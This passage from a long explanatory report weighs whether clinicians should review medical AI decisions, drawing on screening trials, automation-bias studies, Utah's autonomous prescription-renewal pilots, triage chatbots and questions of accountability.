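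The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better if the advice had taken effect automatically. The AI also relied on notes that the officers wrote after talking to and examining the patient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits at the same clinics, found that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Those are substantial improvements in care, but the later trial could not confirm that they made patients healthier.

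Ranji bases his objection on a standard distinction between structures, processes and outcomes in health care. An accurate diagnosis is part of the process, and a patient's recovery is an outcome. Some process measures predict outcomes well, but others became popular despite weak evidence, and they can miss trust, communication and unintended harm. He wants comparisons of clinical outcomes, safety and patients' experience in real clinics before anyone decides that AI should replace clinicians.

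His objection is sound, but the Kenyan trial is a weaker example than it seems. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool would prevent few failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. The objection also applies to the case against clinicians. If a higher diagnostic score does not prove that AI gives better care, a reviewer who lowers the score has not necessarily made care worse.

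### Breast screening and other tasks where review works

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

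*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear mammogram, so they reveal some of what screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
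| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they did 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the results ruled out an appreciable increase in their rate. Nobody yet knows the effect on deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

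The trial supports replacing the second radiologist with AI for many mammograms, but it cannot show what the remaining radiologist contributes, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Endoscopists have also benefited from AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which the AI raised the share found to have an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. He suggests that AI helps in such tasks because its output is easy to check. An endoscopist can quickly look again at a marked spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. In the model, an output that is easy to check should raise *c* and lower *w*.

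Review may also improve text that an AI drafts. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 64.6% for physicians' own texts and 53.3% for unrevised AI drafts. This was a small study of invented scenarios at one hospital. Revising a draft also differs from accepting or rejecting a diagnosis, because a physician can keep the good sentences and correct the bad ones.

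Sorting cases, as in MASAI, can make review worthwhile even for a very accurate AI. The AI that makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases might make 60 of them in the 1,000 cases where it is least certain. If the reviewer from the first example sees only those 1,000 cases, she corrects 24 errors and introduces about 9, so the total falls from 100 to about 85. If she reviews all 10,000, it rises to 159. The benefit depends on the AI's errors being concentrated in the cases where it is uncertain, and she would never see the other 40 errors.

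### How reviewers behave when the AI is wrong

Experiments on automation bias measure how well reviewers still check a case after seeing a wrong answer. Sánchez reports one in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with help from what they believed was a new AI. The researchers had written its suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

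| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is an estimate of *c*. If each group wrongly overrode 1% of correct outputs, review by very experienced radiologists would improve accuracy if the AI was wrong in more than about 2% of cases, and review by inexperienced ones if it was wrong in more than about 5%. But wrong overrides seem to have been far more common than 1%, since all three groups gave a different grade from a correct suggestion about a fifth of the time (middle column). At that rate, review by even the very experienced group would lower accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 28% of cases. Grades on this scale are partly a matter of judgement, though, so many of these disagreements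 may have been minor.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they had its prompts. A hospital that estimates *c* from how well its radiologists read scans without AI will therefore overestimate it. Review still has some value, because readers with the prompts caught some of the cancers that the AI missed.

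Both studies included many more AI errors than radiologists would see in practice. The frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious of the AI, while the absence of real patients might have made them less careful, so they could do better or worse at work than they did in the studies.

Training does not seem to fully protect physicians from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could choose to consult a language model about six written cases. Those whose model gave advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose model gave sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

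People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Asking a doctor to approve a colleague's diagnosis may therefore have some of the same weaknesses as asking her to approve an AI's.

### Losing the skill that review requires

Deskilling would lower *c* over time, because a reviewer has to be able to do the task herself to recognise a mistake. The main direct evidence is a 2025 study, described in detail by Sánchez, of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145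 of 648).

A fall of six percentage points in so short a time would be alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so differences in the patients or the season between the two periods may explain the fall. The endoscopists might also have become less attentive without the AI, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill. One study of one procedure can't show how common deskilling is.

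Even if the effect is real, it would not make AI harmful overall. If a centre's adenoma detection rate rose by 14 percentage points when the AI was on, as in the trial of 685 patients, and fell by 6 when it was off, the AI would have to be off for about 70% of colonoscopies before the losses outweighed the gains. The loss matters more for review, because it affects the doctors who are supposed to notice when the AI fails and take over if it breaks down.

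Deskilling can be used to argue both for and against having clinicians review AI decisions. If reviewers are losing their ability to catch errors, their review becomes less useful each year, but removing them would give them even less practice. A hospital could preserve some of their skill by having them regularly read cases without AI, and it could tell from the results whether they were getting worse.

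### What nobody has measured

The best test of the second premise would compare real patients' health outcomes when an AI acts alone and when a clinician approves each of its decisions. None of the studies above made this comparison. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

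Existing experiments are also short. A clinician who has used a tool for a year may have learned which of its outputs to distrust, which a participant cannot do in a one-hour session. She may instead have stopped checking them. Either change could affect whether her review makes decisions more or less accurate, and an experiment with new users would miss it.

A hospital can find out whether review improves accuracy while still reviewing every case. It has to record the AI's output before the clinician sees it, the clinician's final decision, and what the patient turned out to have. Review makes no difference to the result when the clinician accepts the output, so it improves accuracy if the clinician's changes correct more errors than they introduce.

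In the first example, the reviewer would change 295 of the weaker AI's 10,000 outputs, and 200 of those changes would be right. She would change 139 of the stronger AI's outputs, and only 40 of those changes would be right. To tell whether her review improves accuracy, staff would have to find the correct answer only for the outputs she changed, a few hundred at most, instead of all 10,000. They should also record how serious each error was, in case a few of her corrections prevented most of the harm.

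Overriding an AI tool can remove the evidence needed to judge whether the override was correct. If an endocrinologist rejects a thyroid tool's flag and cancels the biopsy, no pathologist will examine the nodule. The hospital would have to offer the patient repeat scans, possibly for years, to find out whether the endocrinologist had prevented a needless procedure or missed a cancer.

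## What happens when no clinician reviews the decision?

The third premise of the argument for removing the clinician is that the AI is safe enough alone, and that something else can replace whatever the clinician did to keep patients safe. A few systems already act before any clinician has looked at the patient's case, and they provide some direct evidence on this premise. The longest record comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if untreated.

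### Screening for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the images.

1. A member of staff at a primary care clinic, who needs only a few hours' training, photographs each eye twice. One picture centres on the area of sharpest vision and the other on the optic nerve.
2. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are not, the operator takes them again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary.
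3. The software looks for signs that eye doctors also use, such as small bleeds, and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy.
4. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, as do those whose photographs remain unusable. Everyone else returns for another test in 12 months.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten clinics and compared the device's results with an independent centre's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes. The device had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it returned a result for 96.1% of patients. At those rates, among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, it would miss about 13 cases and refer about 84 people without it.

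Thirteen misses are easier to accept because the test is repeated every year. If the second year's errors were independent of the first year's, the software would miss only about two of the 13 again. The real number would be higher, because disease missed once is more likely to be missed again, but the disease usually progresses slowly and becomes easier to see.

Without an autonomous AI test, many patients would not be tested. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to an AI test at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 64% of those with a positive AI result saw a specialist, and the rest gained little from being tested,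 even if the result was accurate.

Other products have done less well. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. So one device's success in its trial is poor evidence that a competitor, or even the same device in another clinic, is safe to use without a clinician's review.

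### Clearing normal X-rays and harmless moles

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays it confidently classifies as normal, and a person reports the rest. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals.

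| | Normal X-rays (429) | Abnormal X-rays (1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI would report as normal | 120 | 10 |
| AI leaves to a radiologist | 309 | 1,090 |

The AI missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, and only one of its ten misses was critical. The radiologists had missed more than a quarter in their original reports. The AI's result is very good for safety, but Oxipit's caution also limits the work saved, because the AI would have cleared only 130 X-rays, or 8.5% of the total.

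*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI design in which the AI's output becomes the final diagnosis when the AI is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer. The article cites an estimate that this sort of triage would reduce radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

In the UK's National Health Service, an AI called DERM assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions, such as moles, in patients whose family doctors suspect cancer. The software can clear lesions as benign without a dermatologist, and a dermatologist sees the suspicious ones. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the service on treatments and devices, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. The evidence review for that decision estimated that DERM flagged about 96% of cancers and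 cleared about 65% of benign lesions. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve urgent referrals to dermatologists.

DERM therefore saves much more specialist time than ChestLink but misses a higher share of disease. NICE also noted that there was little evidence on people with black or brown skin. A hospital could have good overall results for DERM and still know very little about how well it works for these patients.

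### Utah's prescription renewals

Images give an AI most of the information it needs to answer a narrow question, but whether to renew a prescription can depend on anything that has happened to the patient since a doctor last saw her. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents renewals as a promising place to start because they make up roughly 80% of medication activity.

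The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe how Doctronic's system handles a request.

1. The patient confirms her identity and that she lives in Utah, chooses a medicine from a list of about 190, and pays $4.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription.
3. A chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history.
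4. If the system finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor who works for Doctronic.

The list includes psychiatric medicines, birth control, blood thinners and drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. It must ask about side effects and allergies, check for drug interactions and confirm that the medicine still works. The patient or her pharmacist can always ask for a doctor's review.

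The agreement has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample and the cases the AI escalates. Nonalgorithmic reports that the plan requires doctors to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would check only 10% of cases.

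Utah and Doctronic signed the agreement on 6 January 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and called for the programme's immediate suspension in a letter dated 20 April. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine. Patients who keep getting refills without being assessed could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

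State officials refused the next day, saying that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the pilot met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase. But the board also worried about what would happen once the AI renewed prescriptions without this review, which a safe first phase can't show.

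The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another condition that causes internal bleeding. Smith often finds that patients' conditions have changed after six months. Utah has since removed several medicines from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

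### What Utah's figures measure

The results for the first five months, summarised by Fierce Healthcare, look good. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

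The second figure is biased in the AI's favor because Doctronic sought a second physician's opinion only on renewals that the first had questioned, so that opinion could only raise the AI's score. If second physicians had also examined the renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out a fairer comparison, which is to report how often the AI and doctors disagree alongside how often doctors disagree with each other.

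The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, the patient would appear healthy and the physician would agree with the renewal. Agreement is therefore a much better test of how the AI uses its information than of whether it has the right information.

The AI did not approve 28% of cases, and physicians thought it had been overly cautious in about 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but it would change the system's error rate, so the earlier results would no longer fully apply.

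Nonalgorithmic cites data that the radio station KUER published in October, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September. This is hard to reconcile with a recommendation rate of 72%, unless many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation.

Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious safety incidents, but said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could exploit, but the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

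Even 600 renewals without a serious error would rule out only serious error rates above about 1 in 200. The pilot's record also reflects the work of both the AI and the doctors, because seven months after launch it was still in its first phase, with a human in the loop for every renewal. The best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing had therefore produced almost no evidence about what happens when the AI prescribes alone.

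### From refills to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah added three AI pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review.

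In Nolla Health's acne pilot, adults fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their face from five angles. The AI then writes a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the doctors' role changes.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
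| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Having two doctors judge each case independently is better than Doctronic's arrangement, because it also shows how often doctors disagree with each other. But even 600 patients are too few to reveal a rare, serious side effect. The third-stage review of reported side effects may matter more for safety than the monthly sample, as long as patients recognise and report them.

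On 24 November, Utah's AI office published draft rules for the 2027 legislative session. They would let AI systems act before a clinician's review only under temporary agreements like Doctronic's (Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026)). The draft defines "meaningful review" as an evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient, before it reaches the patient, by a licensed provider with authority to reject it. This excludes checking only a sample of outputs, checking them afterwards, confirming that a form is complete, and letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it.

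The draft also does not count review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or too poorly informed to assess a particular output. If legislators kept that wording, an opaque tool supervised only in name could count as autonomous. A hospital could no longer satisfy the rule by asking an endocrinologist to approve flags she could not assess.

### Errors that nobody sees

When a screening AI wrongly flags a healthy patient, a specialist usually discovers the mistake within weeks. When it wrongly clears a sick patient, nobody examines her again until she develops symptoms or has her next test. An autonomous system's reported errors can therefore consist mostly of false alarms, even if its missed cases do more harm. Staff who adjust the system in response to those reports may make it less sensitive.

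A failure is much safer when the system gives no answer than when it gives a wrong one. In a poorly lit Thai hospital, an AI for eye disease failed to grade many images, which was a nuisance, but staff knew that those patients had no result. At Stanford, a chest X-ray network missed almost every case of fluid in the lungs. If it had reported alone there, it would have cleared those patients, and nothing in its reports would have looked wrong. Both failures were cases of distribution shift. A quality check on the image helps with blurred or dark pictures, but not with a sharp scan from an unfamiliar machine.

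A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the disease in its training data without being a sign of it. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, combined X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could therefore do well on the combined data partly by recognising which system an X-ray came from, for example by the metal marker a technician places in the corner. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

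If that network worked alone at the hospital with little pneumonia, the marker would lower the scores of the few patients who had it. Testing on more X-rays from the same two hospitals would not expose the fault, because the marker would be just as useful there. A clinician reading one X-ray would not notice the shortcut either, but she might still see the pneumonia, and that patient would get treatment even if nobody found the fault.

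Clinicians also supply missing context. A doctor renewing a blood thinner may remember that the patient looked pale last month, or may have her latest blood test on the screen. Smith objects to the Utah programme because refills used to give doctors a regular chance to notice such things. Many doctors approve refills in seconds, however, so how much they noticed is unknown. Comparing the AI with ordinary refills, including how often each missed a new problem, would show whether patients are losing anything.

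### A subgroup hidden in the average

Suppose an AI screens 1,000,000 people for a disease that 5% of them, or 50,000, have, and its sensitivity is 90%. Two per cent of the people belong to a subgroup, perhaps patients scanned on an older type of machine. The disease is equally common in this subgroup, so 1,000 of its members have it. Then an update reduces the AI's sensitivity in the subgroup to 60%.

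| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the subgroup | 100 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Missed among everyone else | 4,900 of 49,000 | 4,900 of 49,000 |
| Total missed | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Overall sensitivity | 90.0% | 89.4% |

Missed cases in the subgroup have quadrupled, but overall sensitivity has fallen by only 0.6 percentage points. In most hospitals, a change that small would look like chance.

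A random audit would probably miss it as well. If the AI's specificity is 90%, it clears about 860,000 people. An auditor who checked 1,000 of them at random, and could find every missed case, would expect about 5.8 missed cases before the update and 6.2 after it. If she took 1,000 cleared people from the subgroup, she would expect about 6 before and 23 after, an increase that is hard to overlook. To do that, she has to know which subgroup to examine. She can easily sample by sex, age and scanner, but a group defined by something nobody recorded may never appear in her figures.

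Having a clinician review the AI's decisions would not necessarily protect patients scanned on the old machine. Radiologists may also do worse on these scans, and a radiologist who sees only a handful a month cannot detect the pattern. She would help if her own sensitivity on them had stayed high, because her errors would then differ from the AI's. Removing her takes away that protection, and a hospital can measure how much she provided only by having some clinicians read these scans without the AI.

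### Patients who do not know what matters

Chatbots that advise patients directly face a harder problem than image readers, because they depend on what the patient tells them. The main evidence is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), an Oxford study that Wachter cites against AI-alone care. In the study, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios and answered what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

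Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care, such as a family doctor or an ambulance, in only 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that participants were describing someone else's symptoms, so important details got lost. This probably explains part of the gap. But *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often named the correct condition during the conversation and the participant still gave a different final answer. Having real symptoms might not have prevented that.

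The study is also imperfect evidence about autonomous AI because the participants made the final choice. A system that booked the ambulance itself would not depend on the patient to act on a correct diagnosis. It would still need to get the relevant facts from the patient, and the difficulty of doing so is the strongest evidence in the Oxford result against removing the clinician. The three models tested are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

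In a July 2026 paper, Sivanathan and colleagues argue that nobody has yet shown that language models can safely work alone to triage patients whom no one has already sorted or diagnosed. They do not object to AI that assists clinicians. Eight of the 13 authors are affiliated with a company, Atman Labs, though they declared no conflict of interest.

In one hypothetical case, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot interprets everything she says correctly but doesn't ask how quickly the pain peaked. It considers a tension headache or migraine likely and sends her for routine follow-up.

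The likeliest diagnosis is a poor guide in such a case because the two possible mistakes are so unequal. Let *p* be the probability of a bleed, *M* the harm of missing one and *S* the harm of a needless scan. A scan is worthwhile if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*S*, that is, if

*p* > *S*/(*M* + *S*)

If missing a bleed is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a patient should have a scan whenever the probability of a bleed is above about 0.1%. A chatbot that diagnoses migraine and is right 99% of the time could still be dangerous, because the remaining 1% could include enough bleeds to exceed that threshold.

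The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a full history, the models' diagnoses were 97.5% accurate. When the researchers cut the history to a fifth of the information, the share of cases that a model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models did not consider a wider range of diagnoses. If a system relies on escalation but does not detect when it has too little information, it will not hand over patients who need a doctor.

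Sivanathan and colleagues also explain why more favourable studies might have missed the problem. When AMIE talked to 100 real patients at an urgent care clinic, staff had already sent away anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it. In a telemedicine study co-written by Neal Khosla, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 cases. But the researchers included only visits about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, and the figure covers only cases in which the AI was sufficiently confident.

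The second filter is less of a flaw than Sivanathan and colleagues suggest, because an autonomous system can also apply a confidence threshold and refer patients who fall below it to a doctor. Agreement was lower in the cases below the threshold, at 87.0%, and the threshold removed 82.1% of the entirely wrong diagnoses. The first filter is the more serious flaw. The AI cannot know in advance that a patient has one problem with a clear diagnosis, because finding that out is much of what a doctor does.

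Sivanathan and colleagues' explanation of the failures is less convincing than their evidence. They blame training that rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and pleasing its user, neither of which teaches it how bad a missed diagnosis is. But developers can train a model for other goals, as Google did when it trained AMIE on simulated consultations with a critic. The paper also cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which AI that conducted a systematic interview before diagnosing did better than AI that let the user lead. The interviewing AI's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. But the symptoms were everyday ones, so the study is weak evidence about rare emergencies.

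They propose testing models on simulated patients who leave out important facts, with a score that penalises a missed emergency far more than a needless referral. The score should still penalise needless referrals somewhat, or a chatbot could pass by sending everyone to hospital. Developers would then have to show that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. This last requirement is the most demanding, and the only one that would justify letting the AI act alone. In one review they cite, only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

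### What the working systems have in common

The systems with the best evidence do narrow tasks, and someone can eventually check whether they were right. They also send the patient to a clinician whenever the answer is not a confident "no". Utah's refill system, if it reaches the third phase, would meet these conditions less fully.

| System | What the AI settles alone | What a clinician sees | How a mistake could come to light |
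|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | No referral needed | Positive results and unusable images | Next year's test |
| Chest X-rays | The X-ray is normal | Every other X-ray | A later scan, or symptoms |
| Skin lesions | The lesion is benign | Suspicious lesions | The lesion changes and the patient returns |
| Utah refills, third phase | The prescription continues | Escalated cases and a random sample | A side effect, if somebody connects it with the drug |

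A narrow task makes validation possible. Abràmoff and colleagues could test one question in 900 people because every patient had the same photographs taken and there were only two possible results. Patients could bring thousands of conditions to an open-ended chatbot, and many of those conditions would appear once or not at all in a trial of the same size. A developer could divide the work into separate tasks and test each one, perhaps starting with uncomplicated urinary infections, but the chatbot would first have to identify which task each patient belonged to.

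It also helps to be able to check the AI's decisions against something other than the opinion of the doctor it might replace. Eye screening can be checked against more detailed images, and skin triage against biopsies. For refills, Utah mainly measures how often the AI agrees with physicians, who often disagreed with each other about whether they needed more information. To learn whether the refills are safe, the state would have to follow patients and compare their side effects, hospital admissions and missed doses with those of people who renewed through a clinic.

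None of these systems needs a clinician to read an explanation before the result takes effect, but they all need a clinician to be available afterwards. That follow-up can easily fail, as it did for the young people who had positive eye tests but never saw a specialist. An AI that works well in a city clinic could do much less good in a town where the nearest ophthalmologist has a six-month waiting list.

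Acne treatment is a more promising candidate for AI without clinician review than most prescribing, because the patient can see whether it works and the disease is rarely dangerous. But some acne medicines can harm a fetus, and a face scan cannot show that a patient is pregnant, so the AI has to ask about pregnancy and rely on the patient knowing the answer.

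## Who answers for a decision that no one reviewed or could explain?

Suppose Utah's refill system reaches its third phase and renews a blood thinner for a woman who has recently developed a stomach ulcer. She bleeds and ends up in hospital. No doctor reviewed her request, and nobody can work out why the system approved it. Even if the system makes fewer such mistakes than doctors do, she will want to know who is responsible and who will pay. The fourth premise of the argument for removing the clinician is that nothing else of comparable importance is lost, but a loss of accountability might be that important.

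### Choosing which risks a patient should take

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, defend the clinician's role on this ground in a commentary in the Annals of Internal Medicine (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but their argument is about what to do after the diagnosis.

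1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and often no answer is simply correct.
2. Real patients often differ from those in trials in their other illnesses, their circumstances or their goals, so good care often departs from the textbook answer.
3. Somebody must answer for that departure.
4. A clinician can do so only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome.
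5. An AI has nothing to lose, so it cannot take over this responsibility, however accurate it becomes.

Blood thinners show why a clinical decision may have no correct answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug lowers a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% but raises her risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. Among 100 such patients, it prevents three strokes and causes two bleeds a year. Even perfect predictions would not settle whether to take it, because that depends on how bad the patient thinks each outcome is. Someone who thinks a stroke is twice as bad as a bleed should take the drug, but someone who has nearly died of a bleed and thinks another would be twice as bad as a stroke should refuse it.

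But the patient has to weigh these risks, and she has a larger stake in the result than any doctor. An AI could describe the risks and ask her which she fears more. A doctor may still help her work out what she wants, especially if she is ill or frightened, but that is different from taking responsibility for the decision on her behalf.

Parsons and Rodman also argue that being answerable for an outcome changes how a clinician weighs the options. This can make the decision worse. An endocrinologist who fears a lawsuit, for example, might order a biopsy of a nodule she believes is harmless. Their more persuasive point is that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

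Some decisions depend very little on how a patient weighs the risks. Nearly everyone with signs of diabetic eye disease would want to see a specialist, so a screening programme can choose one referral threshold for all its patients. Prescription renewals are harder to classify. When a patient starts a blood thinner, she and her doctor choose between the risks, and a renewal continues that choice for as long as nothing important, such as a new ulcer, has changed. The need to weigh risks with the patient is therefore a good reason to involve a clinician in starting a blood thinner, or in reconsidering it after a new illness, but a poor reason to have one check every retinal photograph.

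### Could a company own the decision?

Parsons and Rodman say that owning a decision involves reasoning about the case, having something to lose, and answering for the result. An institution can do the last two without a clinician involved in each case. Hospital laboratories already report many automated blood results that no doctor has checked individually, and the laboratory's director answers for their quality. The comparison with AI works for findings, such as a potassium level or a clear retinal scan, but less well for treatment, because laboratories do not choose treatments.

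A company that pays for its AI's errors also has something to lose. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 renewals, a tenth of the injured patients file claims, and the average claim costs $500,000. The company would pay out $5 per renewal, more than the $4 that Doctronic charges, so it would have to make the AI safer or stop. If only one in a hundred injured patients filed a claim, the company would pay out 50 cents per renewal and could profitably leave the error rate alone. An insurer would face the same problem, since it learns about errors mainly from claims. Financial liability therefore works best for errors that patients notice, and they often don't notice an autonomous system's missed diagnoses.

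Utah has also tried to keep a doctor's name on each decision. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in the state's pilots is issued under a physician's licence, so that a practitioner is accountable for every order. But under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not discipline a doctor who has no contact with the patient and whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

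This is fair to the doctor, who could hardly answer for a request she never saw, but it also means her name adds very little accountability. By Parsons and Rodman's standard, she does not own the decision, because she has not reasoned about it. It would be more honest to name the company as the responsible party, and to name a doctor the patient can reach.

### Who pays when a clinician approved the output

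When AI only assists, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. An opinion piece in KevinMD (2026) criticises vendor contracts that reinforce this by putting all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence, even for software that writes suicide risk assessments.

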